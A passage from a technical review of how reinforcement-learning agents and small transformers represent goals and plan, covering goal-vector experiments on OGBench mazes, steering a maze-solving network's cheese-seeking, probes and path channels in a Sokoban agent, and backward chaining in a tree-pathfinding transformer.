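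A robot has infinitely many states, so in practice Park and colleagues train a dot-product critic and then give its goal vector to a separate learner in place of the raw goal. They tested this with three different learners on 13 tasks from OGBench, a standard collection of recordings for goal-reaching tasks. The average success rate rose from 34 to 41 percent with the first learner, from 33 to 39 with the second, and from 20 to 23 with the third. The first learner improved most on object manipulation, from 35 to 60 percent on two cubes and from 46 to 72 on mixed objects. Its success rate fell from 52 to 46 percent in a large maze with a point-shaped agent, and from 47 to 31 in a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball.

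On two puzzles shown as images, the method scored zero, while the ordinary network with raw goals scored 22 and 65. The distances probably didn't cause the failure, because a raw-goal network that processed the current and goal images separately also scored zero. For these puzzles, the network seems to need to compare the goal with the current state early in its processing.

Only one of Park and colleagues' experiments used exact distances, on the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a button toggles that button and its neighbors. Describing boards by their distances from 64 random boards made learning faster and more successful than using the raw buttons. However, they encoded both the current board and the goal this way, so the improvement could have come from either encoding.

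### Exact, corrupted and random goal vectors

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a policy perfect distances improves its performance in OGBench's mazes. They replaced the learned goal vectors with true distances from up to 256 landmarks, computed by breadth-first search over the squares of each maze, and kept the rest of the training the same. In the table, GCIVL is a value-based learner, CRL is Eysenbach and colleagues' contrastive method, and scores are success rates in percent.

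| Agent and maze | Learner | Learned vector | Exact vector | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| Ant, medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| Ant, large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
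| Point, medium | CRL | 37.8 | 57.4 | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Point, large | CRL | 35.4 | 43.0 | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Ant, medium | CRL | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| Ant, large | CRL | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

Six of the nine differences are indistinguishable from zero. Of the other three, two favor the exact vector and one favors the learned one. Some of the intervals are too wide to conclude much from, because some rows have as few as two training runs. The large ant maze has eight runs per condition, and its interval makes a big improvement unlikely.

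The learned vectors might already have been good enough, so Sakib and colleagues also made the exact vectors worse. They added fixed random noise, either to all distances or only to the longest quarter. To measure the damage, they reconstructed the distance from state s to goal g by finding the best route through a landmark:

d̂(s, g) = min_i [d(a_i, s) + φ_i(g)]

where a_i is the i-th landmark. At the strongest noise on long distances, the reconstruction still ranked nearby goals almost perfectly, but its correlation with the true ranking of distant goals fell from 1.00 to −0.41. Distant goals now tended to come out in reverse order. In the large ant maze, this cost GCIVL 6.4 points and CRL 5.1 points, both within the margin of error. None of the 16 corrupted settings moved the score by more than 7.6 points. Sakib and colleagues do not claim that the effect is zero, because several intervals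 extend beyond the five points they had set as a tolerance.

The reconstruction probably exaggerates the damage, because taking the minimum picks out the entries that the noise has lowered most. In the ten-square maze, with A as the state, F as the goal, and D and G as landmarks, the route through D takes 3 + 1 = 4 steps and the route through G takes 2 + 4 = 6, so the formula correctly gives 4. If noise lowers G's entry from 4 to 0, the formula gives 2, even though D's entry is still right. A network that combines all 256 entries could average much of the noise away, so a badly corrupted vector may still contain usable distances.

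The last condition avoids this objection by giving every square of the maze a list of random numbers unrelated to distance. In the large ant maze, GCIVL scored 31.9 with these random numbers, 30.0 with exact distances, and 32.2 with learned vectors.

The same learner scored only 15.7 with the raw goal, so all three kinds of vector doubled the score, even though the random code contains no geometry. At least part of the advantage of learned vectors over raw goals in this maze may come from making goals easier to tell apart.

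### The agent's own position

The same random codes had a much larger effect when Sakib and colleagues attached them to the agent's current state, raising the score in the large ant maze to about 71. Attaching exact distances to the state raised it less, to 64.7, and adding noise to those distances improved the result.

These codes require a map of the maze, so Sakib and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't. It adds sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates to the input:

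[s; sin(2πB·xy); cos(2πB·xy)]

where xy is the agent's position and B is a fixed random matrix. These random Fourier features raised GCIVL's score from 32.2 to 83.9 with learned goal vectors, and from 15.7 to 71.0 with raw goals. The learned vector was therefore still worth 12.9 points once the agent's position was easier to read.

Only two of the 29 numbers in an ant's observation give its position. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall have nearly the same coordinates but may require opposite moves, which could explain why spreading positions apart helps. But the slowest waves worked best, and at about eight squares long, they change little between neighboring squares. Sakib and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism, but they did rule out some alternatives. A wider policy network made no difference, and rescaling the two coordinates cut the score to 7.1. The result fits an earlier finding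 in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) that performance often depends less on the learned values than on how the policy is extracted from them and how well it generalizes.

Accurate distances did help in one variant. The usual network concatenates the state and the goal vector. Sakib and colleagues instead used cross-attention, in which the state determines how much weight each landmark's distance gets. With cross-attention in both the policy and the critic, exact vectors scored 63.2 and learned ones 36.1. The insensitivity to geometry therefore comes partly from the standard architecture.

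Cross-attention could compute the landmark formula above, but the trained networks don't seem to use it that way. In two of them, routes through the landmark with the most attention averaged 9.0 and 11.8 squares, compared with 5.4 through the best landmark and 11.3 through a random one. Attention favored landmarks near the goal, wherever the agent was. The networks may have used the distances to locate the goal rather than to find a route to it. Giving this variant random codes would show how much of its improvement depends on the distances.

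### Label or location

A random code contains no information about where its square is, so during training the network must learn which square each code stands for. The network's weights, not the goal vector, then store how to reach each square.

This fits a behavior selector, but it also fits a reactive rule that turns the code into a location and then uses that location and the agent's own to compute the move. The scores do not rule out planning either, since a network could look up the location and then search a map stored in its weights.

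In a fixed maze, the random code is both value-sufficient and action-sufficient, at least to the nearest square, because the values and actions can be worked out from the maze and the goal's square. The random code gives each square a distinct vector, so its tie with the exact vectors does not contradict Hyeon and colleagues, whose value-trained encoder could merge goals that need different actions. The raw goal is also sufficient but scored half as much, so the form of the information matters as well as the amount.

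For the same reason, a probe would not help here. Sakib and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could predict distances almost perfectly whether it was given the learned vector, a random projection or the goal's two coordinates. Changing the task would be more informative, and three tests could help distinguish between the possibilities.

One way to test whether a policy uses the geometry in its goal vector is to withhold some squares as goals during training. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) calls success at such goals unseen-goal generalization. A policy that relies on random codes should fail at a withheld square because it never saw that square's code in training. Exact distances relate the new square to familiar ones, so a policy that uses this geometry could still reach it, unlike one that uses the vector only to select a learned behavior. OGBench's five test goals probably don't test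 this, because hindsight relabeling turns every visited square into a training goal.

Another test is to pair a familiar state with a familiar goal that never followed it in the recordings. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) calls this combinatorial generalization. A selector that has only memorized recorded routes has none for such a pair. But the paper also shows that training by imitation doesn't guarantee success on these pairs, so failure wouldn't prove that the policy is a selector. Success is ambiguous too, because value learning can join two recordings during training and store the result. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) therefore treats pairs whose recordings share a waypoint as a separate case.

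The third is to change the maze and recompute the vector without retraining the policy. If a wall closes C in the ten-square maze while the goal is D, B's distance rises from 2 to 8 and E's from 4 to 6. An agent at A that compares its neighbors' distances will now correctly go down. One that has learned the old vector as a label for D will keep moving right or move erratically. Because the new vector would be unlike any in training, a fairer test would train on several layouts and test on another. Even a correct detour would not be evidence that the network plans, because the researcher did the search when computing the distances.

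### Beyond a single maze

Treating goals as labels works well in these mazes because there are few goals to learn. The lookup table for the large ant maze covers only 736 squares, and the walls are the same in training and testing. When the task is to arrange cubes on a table, each added cube multiplies the number of possible arrangements, and the recordings cover only a small part of them. A policy then has to relate new goals to old ones, and random labels would not help with that. Park and colleagues' largest gains, and the losses that Hyeon and colleagues traced to value-trained encoders, both come from manipulation tasks.

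Sakib and colleagues limit their conclusions to navigation from state measurements. Their changes did not help the point-shaped agent, whose observation is already mostly its position. Cross-attention did no better than the standard design on two manipulation tasks. The team has not tested the position features on images. Exact distances are hard to compute for a robot arm, so the main experiment would be difficult to repeat with one.

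Lights Out would be a good puzzle on which to repeat the experiment, because search gives exact distances and most goals would never occur in training. The larger of Park and colleagues' two boards has about 17 million configurations, compared with one million recorded steps. Encoding only the goal, once with distances and once with random codes, would show whether a policy uses the geometry when it can't memorize every goal.

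## Agents that see their goal: a maze solver and a Sokoban player

Outcome-conditioned models receive their goal as a separate input, which may be a number, a vector or a random code. Other agents receive only a picture of their surroundings, and their goal is an object in that picture, such as a piece of cheese in a maze. The network has to find the object among the walls and floor, so reading its location from the activations is less trivial than recovering a goal that was supplied as an input. MemoryDT also had to find its instruction in the scene, but its user supplied a commanded return as well.

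A record of where the goal is differs from a plan for reaching it. In the ten-square maze used earlier, a record of the goal D includes only that square, while a plan for reaching it from A also includes B and C. Editing the record of the goal should redirect any agent that uses it, whether or not the agent plans. To find a plan, a researcher has to look for the agent's representations of the squares along the way and test whether editing them changes the route.

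### Cheese near the corner

The maze solver is a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. During training, the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner were almost the same thing.

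In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the cheese outside the region where it appeared in training and watched where the agent went. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to any square. The paths to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same, then split at a point they call the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with such a square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. In many of the others, it headed for the corner.

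Three distances helped predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was less likely to do so if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. A logistic regression using all three was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese.

Mini and colleagues emphasize the straight-line distance because only the number of steps would matter to an optimal agent. They infer that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin. Dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 points, and its coefficient was zero or close to zero in 5 of the 13 networks they compared, each trained with a cheese region of a different size. In all 13, a larger number of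 steps predicted a lower chance of the agent going to the cheese.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which the strongest positive activations appeared wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the values in all 11 with the values from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. We would not expect the first figure to be near 100 percent, because two cheese locations often call for the same turn. The second figure would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they probably carry something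 else too.

Mini and colleagues then tried a much smaller edit, setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in a single channel, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the size of the edit by hand, and such an isolated spike may never occur naturally. This is less of a concern because swapping in activations that the network itself produced in other mazes also redirects the agent.

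To measure the redirection, they removed the cheese from the maze, edited the activations to point to each open square in turn, and computed

P = (π(a₁) · π(a₂) · … · π(a_t))^(1/t)

where π(a_i) is the probability of the correct move at step i of the direct path. P is thus an average probability per step. In 13 × 13 mazes it came to 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. These are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would walk the whole path without a mistake only 2.6 percent of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

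Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels. The edits worked less well the further the chosen square was from the path to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway.

### A cheese vector and a corner vector

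Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors. The cheese vector is the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, with the agent at its starting point. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no effect.

Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese from the network. In two of their examples, the agent behaved just as it did when they removed the cheese from the maze, though in a third it did not. This reading also explains why adding the vector fails, since the network can already see the cheese. A vector that represented how strongly the agent pursues cheese in general should work when added as well as when subtracted, and in any maze, but this one transfers to another maze only if the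 cheese there is within about two squares of its original position.

To make the corner vector, Mini and colleagues edited a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and it often worked in other mazes. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of the corner. By analogy with the cheese vector, it might instead make the network respond as if there were an open path in the corner, which would attract an agent that already tends to go that way. The two vectors also worked together. In one example, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

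### What redirection leaves open

The edits show that the cheese's location is readable and affects the agent's actions. They also show that the network combines this location with the state, because the agent can reach an edited location only if its turns fit the walls.

These edits do not show that the network plans, because they change only the destination and not the squares between it and the agent. All three programs in the small maze, including the lookup table, would also change course if someone overwrote their goal. With 15 layers, the network might trace the whole route through the image before each move, or it might have learned which openings tend to lead in the right direction.

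The uneven results are weak evidence against a general route finder that simply takes the marked square as its goal. Breadth-first search, for example, would reach a marked square in the bottom-right corner as reliably as one anywhere else. But the network could also contain a good route finder along with a separate tendency to move toward the top right, which can override it.

The channels marked the cheese even in places where it never appeared in training. When the agent went to the corner, the likely cause was therefore how much weight later layers gave the cheese, not a failure to locate it. An operator who checked only whether the network had found the cheese would have missed the problem.

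### A puzzle that punishes bad first moves

Researchers have found better evidence of planning in agents that play Sokoban. The player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent built as a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. When a layer updates, it computes each square's new numbers from the stored numbers for that square and its neighbors, the output of another layer, and the board. The agent runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each pass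 is called a tick. The stored numbers carry over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

The agent learned by trial and error from rewards. In the version that later studies used, each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, pushing a box onto a target adds 1, and finishing the level adds 10. Researchers call such an agent model-free because nothing in its design simulates the game. If it predicts the effects of its moves, it must have learned to do so because this led to more reward.

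Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition of planning than the one used so far. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

### Reading a route one square at a time

They looked for two pieces of information about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
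- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so Bush and colleagues recorded whole episodes and labeled the squares afterward. They then trained linear probes to predict a square's answer from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. Each probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to memorize.

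The probes did far better than similar probes on the raw board. Adding the activations of the eight neighboring squares to a probe's input barely helped, so the network seems to store information about each square at that square. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The comparison with the raw board is weaker than it looks. A probe on the raw board receives only one square or a patch of nine, while the numbers stored at a square can reflect the whole board after several ticks. The comparison therefore shows that the network has gathered relevant information from elsewhere on the board, which a reactive network would also need to do.

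### How the routes form and change

The arrows also change from tick to tick. In levels designed to make this visible, Bush and colleagues saw paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Several paths often grew at once. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that saves work by searching from both ends, though the usual algorithms extend only one path at a time.

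Some paths changed after they had formed. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing it there would have sealed the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route for the same box replaced these arrows. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, and then one path moved to a free target.

Bush and colleagues take these changes as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. But these are selected examples, and a network that improved its guesses in some other way could produce similar pictures. In a stricter test, the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of an episode, and the arrows shifted to a way around it. A list of memorized routes would be unlikely to contain that detour.

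They also removed the player from the board. The network still drew paths from boxes to targets, although in some levels the paths faded after many steps. These paths could not have been a forecast of the player's next moves, because there was no player.

### Making the agent take the longer way

The arrows could still be a by-product of choosing actions. If the network picked each move some other way, its route could still be as predictable as the lookup table's, and the arrows would match its later moves without influencing them.

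Bush and colleagues answered this by editing the arrows. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the agent walks the route and 200 where it pushes a box along it. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent.

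| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits on the short route resemble the last test in the small maze, where deleting the record of C made the search go down from A. These edits change what the network stores about squares the agent has not reached, and the agent's route changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues edited only the beginning of the long route, and in their examples the network filled in the arrows for the rest.

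The test has two weak points. First, the arrow at the start of the long route may act directly on the next move, so part of the success could come from pushing the agent in the right direction once. Second, the random vectors worked surprisingly often, with results that varied widely from one set to the next, so any damage along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. At the third layer, though, the success rate for boxes was 80.6 percent, against 4.1 percent with random vectors, a gap that is hard to attribute to damage.

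### The same test on hard levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then edited the activations to favor a different direction and counted how often the agent followed it.

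The accuracy in the table is an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. The best case counts an edit as a success if the agent followed at least one of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end. All figures are percentages.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
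| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The network evidently relies much more on the boxes' routes than on the other quantities, even though a probe can read some of the others fairly well. Many of the failed edits would have made the agent push a box against a wall that the box later had to leave. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

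These results seem to conflict with those of Bush and colleagues, who had more success with the agent's route than with the box's. The levels probably explain the difference. Bush and colleagues tested the agent's route on levels where the agent had to walk a long way without pushing a box. On ordinary levels, much of the agent's path follows from which box it is pushing and where.

The 2024 edits are less direct evidence of planning than those of Bush and colleagues, although the levels were harder. They changed the activations only at the square where the box or the agent currently was, and an edit there could change the next move even in a network with no plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the effect was incomplete because the activations at all the other squares still represented the old route.

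### Time to think

If the network builds its plan step by step, more steps should improve the plan. Researchers can test this by showing the agent the first board several times before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percent, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16. Bush and colleagues found that their probes' predictions of the agent's later behavior became more accurate over 15 extra ticks. The agent also began to benefit from extra time at about the time in training when the probes began to work, although many things improve together early in training.

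This account fits the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without the extra time, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early. A greedy first push can make a level unsolvable, and the extra time let the network find a route that avoided it.

The agent also gains time without help. At the start of some levels it walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. Each step costs 0.1, so this looks like a mistake that training should have removed. Taufeeque and colleagues present several results that suggest otherwise:

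- The probe's picture of the plan was worse at the start of a circle than at the same point in other episodes (51 against 68 percent), and then improved faster.
- Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60 percent of levels.
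- An agent that could stand still at a lower cost than moving replaced many of its circles with pauses.

A reactive agent would gain nothing from pacing in a circle, because the board is the same at the end. An agent with memory could gain from it without planning, for instance by spreading information slowly across the board. The pacing is therefore evidence of planning only together with the probes, which show what changes inside the agent while it paces.

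### How the network extends a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, moved from probing to analyzing the weights. They inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network and found that many can be read without a probe. In a channel for "down", a high activation at a square means that a box there will move down. They call these path channels and count 59, including channels for the agent's own movements and channels that combine several directions.

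To check these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, so that the network had to recompute it from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. The memory of the route therefore matters to the agent's success, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this memory is a by-product.

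The weights between path channels show how a route grows. Consider a simplified example with a box at P and a target at W, and enough space around them for the agent to get behind the box:

```
P  Q  R
S  ■  T
U  V  W
```

The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. The network first detects the box and the target and activates squares next to them. Small filters that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels then lengthen each piece of the plan one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target.

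| Stage | Route by way of U | Route by way of R |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Down at P, right at V | Right at P, down at T |
| Extension | Down at S, right at U | Right at Q, down at R |
| Choice | Down wins at P | Right loses at P and the route fades |

Each route grows from both ends, so both are complete after one extension. They conflict only at P, where the box can go in only one direction. There the channels for different directions inhibit each other, and the strongest one suppresses the rest. In the real network, "down" has a slight built-in advantage over "right", which breaks ties. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between these two channels in a level like this, both routes stayed active.

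Now suppose there is a wall at U. Walls produce negative activations, and the same kernels that extend a route carry these activations back along it, from U to S and then to P. "Down" weakens at P and "right" replaces it, which is a form of backtracking. When the researchers forced the activations at a wall to be positive in a 20 × 20 level, the network's route went straight through the wall.

These kernels form part of a model of the game. The kernel for "down" activates the square below because that is where a pushed box ends up. Some of the network's memory also tracks the order of moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels holds the first move and another holds the second until the first is done.

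The strongest evidence for this account may come from changing the weights. The agent was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and its long routes break down on much larger ones. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level, which there would be little reason to expect if the kernels had been misidentified. For large boards, the researchers also have to replace the final layer, which accepts only one board size.

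A separate group of channels holds only the next action. Editing these changed the agent's move as intended in about 99 percent of cases, compared with 86.3 percent for the box channels and 53.2 percent for the agent channels. In this network the next-action channels read from the channels that hold the route, contrary to the assumption behind the by-product objection that the action comes first and the route merely reflects it.

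Taufeeque and colleagues also criticize the earlier probes for giving weight to channels that only correlate with the route. For the agent's movements, the best probe edits worked 20.7 percent of the time, far less often than edits to the channels. The probes were roughly right about the boxes, which matter most, since those edits worked 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for channel edits.

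The account is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They analyzed one network in detail, though they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four others. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence and preliminary results from a simple version of Pac-Man, so planning may not require the DRC design.

### Whether this is search for a goal

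The Sokoban agent plans by the definition used so far, because it computes future moves before acting, and changing those moves changes what it does. It is less clear whether it searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not do this, because they had found no sign of two plans at the same time and a probe for the value of a plan had failed.

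The circuit study found the competing plans. It also suggests that the probe for value failed because the network has no separate score for each plan. Instead, the strength of a route's activations serves as the score, and it depends on walls and targets but not on length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes, whereas a textbook search would have compared their lengths.

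They also claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal may differ from the one that training rewarded. Here the difference is slight, since the reward penalizes every step but the activations that act as a score don't depend on the number of steps. Someone who reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that compare explicit scores could reject the label and still accept every finding about the circuit.

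Planning has been demonstrated in the Sokoban agent, whose goal has no serious fault, but not in the maze solver, whose goal has a known fault. To test for both together, one could train a Sokoban agent on levels whose targets are always near one corner, then move the targets and see where the backward paths begin. If they began at the old corner, the network would be planning competently toward the wrong place, and the error would be visible in the path channels before the agent moved.

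## Transformers that find a path to a named target

Finding a path through a graph is a cleaner test than Sokoban, where a level has many solutions, so it is hard to say exactly what the agent's network should compute. The input lists the connections between nodes and gives the start and target as one token each, and the transformer outputs the nodes along a route. The right first move often depends on connections several steps away. Researchers can also generate a new graph for every example, so the transformer can't rely on memorized routes.

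### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on binary trees with 16 nodes. Each example lists the 15 edges in random order, then gives the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children. The transformer predicts the path from the root to the goal one node at a time.

The network has six layers with one attention head each, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees. The paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labeled trees of this size, far too many to memorize.

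A smaller tree shows how the network does this:

```
        R
       / \
      K   L
     / \   \
    M   N   P
       / \
      Q   S
```

Suppose the goal is S, three edges away from R. At R, the network has to choose between K and L. Working down from the top could mean trying both branches, but working up from S involves no choices because every node has only one parent. The trained network works upward, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. The table follows the last input token, R, from which the network predicts the next node.

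| Layer | What the attention head copies to the last token | Nodes stored there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, S | S |
| 2 | N, from the edge N → S | S, N |
| 3 | K, from the edge K → N | S, N, K |
| 4 | R, from the edge R → K | S, N, K, R |

The climb has reached the current node, so the next step is to K, the node just below it. The network outputs K, then repeats the process with K as the last token.

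Layer 1 also prepares the edge list for this climb by copying each edge's upper node into the position of its lower node. A linear probe at the lower node's position recovered the edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. Each later head can then find the edge whose lower node matches the last node reached and copy that edge's upper node.

This is planning by the definition used so far, because the network computes N, a node it will visit later, before it moves to K. The Sokoban agent also built its routes partly backward from the targets, but it could spread the work over many passes through its layers, while this transformer does it in one pass.

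### Goals more than five edges away

Layer 1 fetches the goal, so the remaining five layers can climb at most five edges. When the goal is further than that from the root, the network does part of the climbing at other positions, such as commas, that hold nothing else it needs. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. For example, if the last token holds the climb from the goal G through C to B, and a comma holds a separate climb from B through E to A, a later layer can join them at B to give the path A, E, B, C, G.

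Brinkmann and colleagues call the starting points of these extra climbs subgoals, but the goal does not influence them. The goal comes after the edge list, so the causal mask prevents the comma positions from attending to it. Each register position tends to start from the same node label in every tree. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. The network stores pieces of path that may be useful, and only the last token connects them to the goal.

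If the pieces are not enough, the network's last two layers use a heuristic that favors non-leaf children of the current node. At K in the small tree, the heuristic favors N over M, and would do so even if the goal were M. Ignoring the goal works surprisingly well when the goal is far away, because a long path through a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches.

### Tests of the backward climb

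If the account is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, swapping each head's output between such trees. The network kept close to 100 percent of its performance for goals up to five edges away. For more distant goals, swaps in the first four layers still did little harm, but swaps in the last two made the network assign high probability to wrong answers, so those heads must do something else on long paths.

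A head that contributed nothing would also pass this test, since replacing its output would do no harm, so other evidence is needed. In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of the register tokens after layer 4 with those from a different tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five and a significant one beyond that. This fits the account, which predicts that the extra climbs start to matter when the path is too long for a single climb to finish in the available layers.

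The evidence comes from one network, which was trained on shuffled edge lists but analyzed only on lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary observations suggest that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

### Maps of a maze

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, studied how transformers store the layout itself. Their mazes are also written as text, with a shuffled list of open connections between squares followed by the start, the target and a marker after which the model writes its path. They trained a linear probe for each side of each square to predict whether there was a wall, and every probe read the residual stream at that marker. For their best model, with about 9.6 million parameters, the probes recovered most of the maze from this single vector.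 Accuracy was over 90 percent and peaked in an early layer. The outer walls inflate this figure because they are always present. In a 6 × 6 maze, 24 of the 144 probes can score perfectly by always predicting a wall.

The same map of the maze would serve any target, so the map alone doesn't determine a route. The model almost always used the target, even when it failed to use the layout. On 6 × 6 mazes with forks, 99.2 percent of its paths ended at the target, but only 84.0 percent stayed within the walls. On 7 × 7 mazes, which were larger than the dense mazes it had trained on, 98.4 percent reached the target but only 29.7 percent stayed within the walls.

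In a smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found what they call an adjacency head, which attends to squares one open step from the current square. Another head attends to the token that closes the description of the target, and they suggest a later head uses its output to look up the target. But the smaller model had no clear linear map, so the map and these heads have not been shown to be parts of one mechanism. The evidence is also correlational, because the study did not change any activations.

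In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) changed a transformer's activations using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a longer list of numbers, only a few of which may be active at once. This restriction encourages each number to represent one recognizable feature, such as an open connection between two particular squares.

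Two six-layer models with about 19 million parameters each solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of mazes. In both, heads in the first layer gather the two squares of a connection at the semicolon that follows it, much as the tree model's first layer gathers the two ends of an edge. One model, nicknamed Terry, has a single feature for each connection. The other, Stan, has a specific feature for each connection plus a general one shared by all connections.

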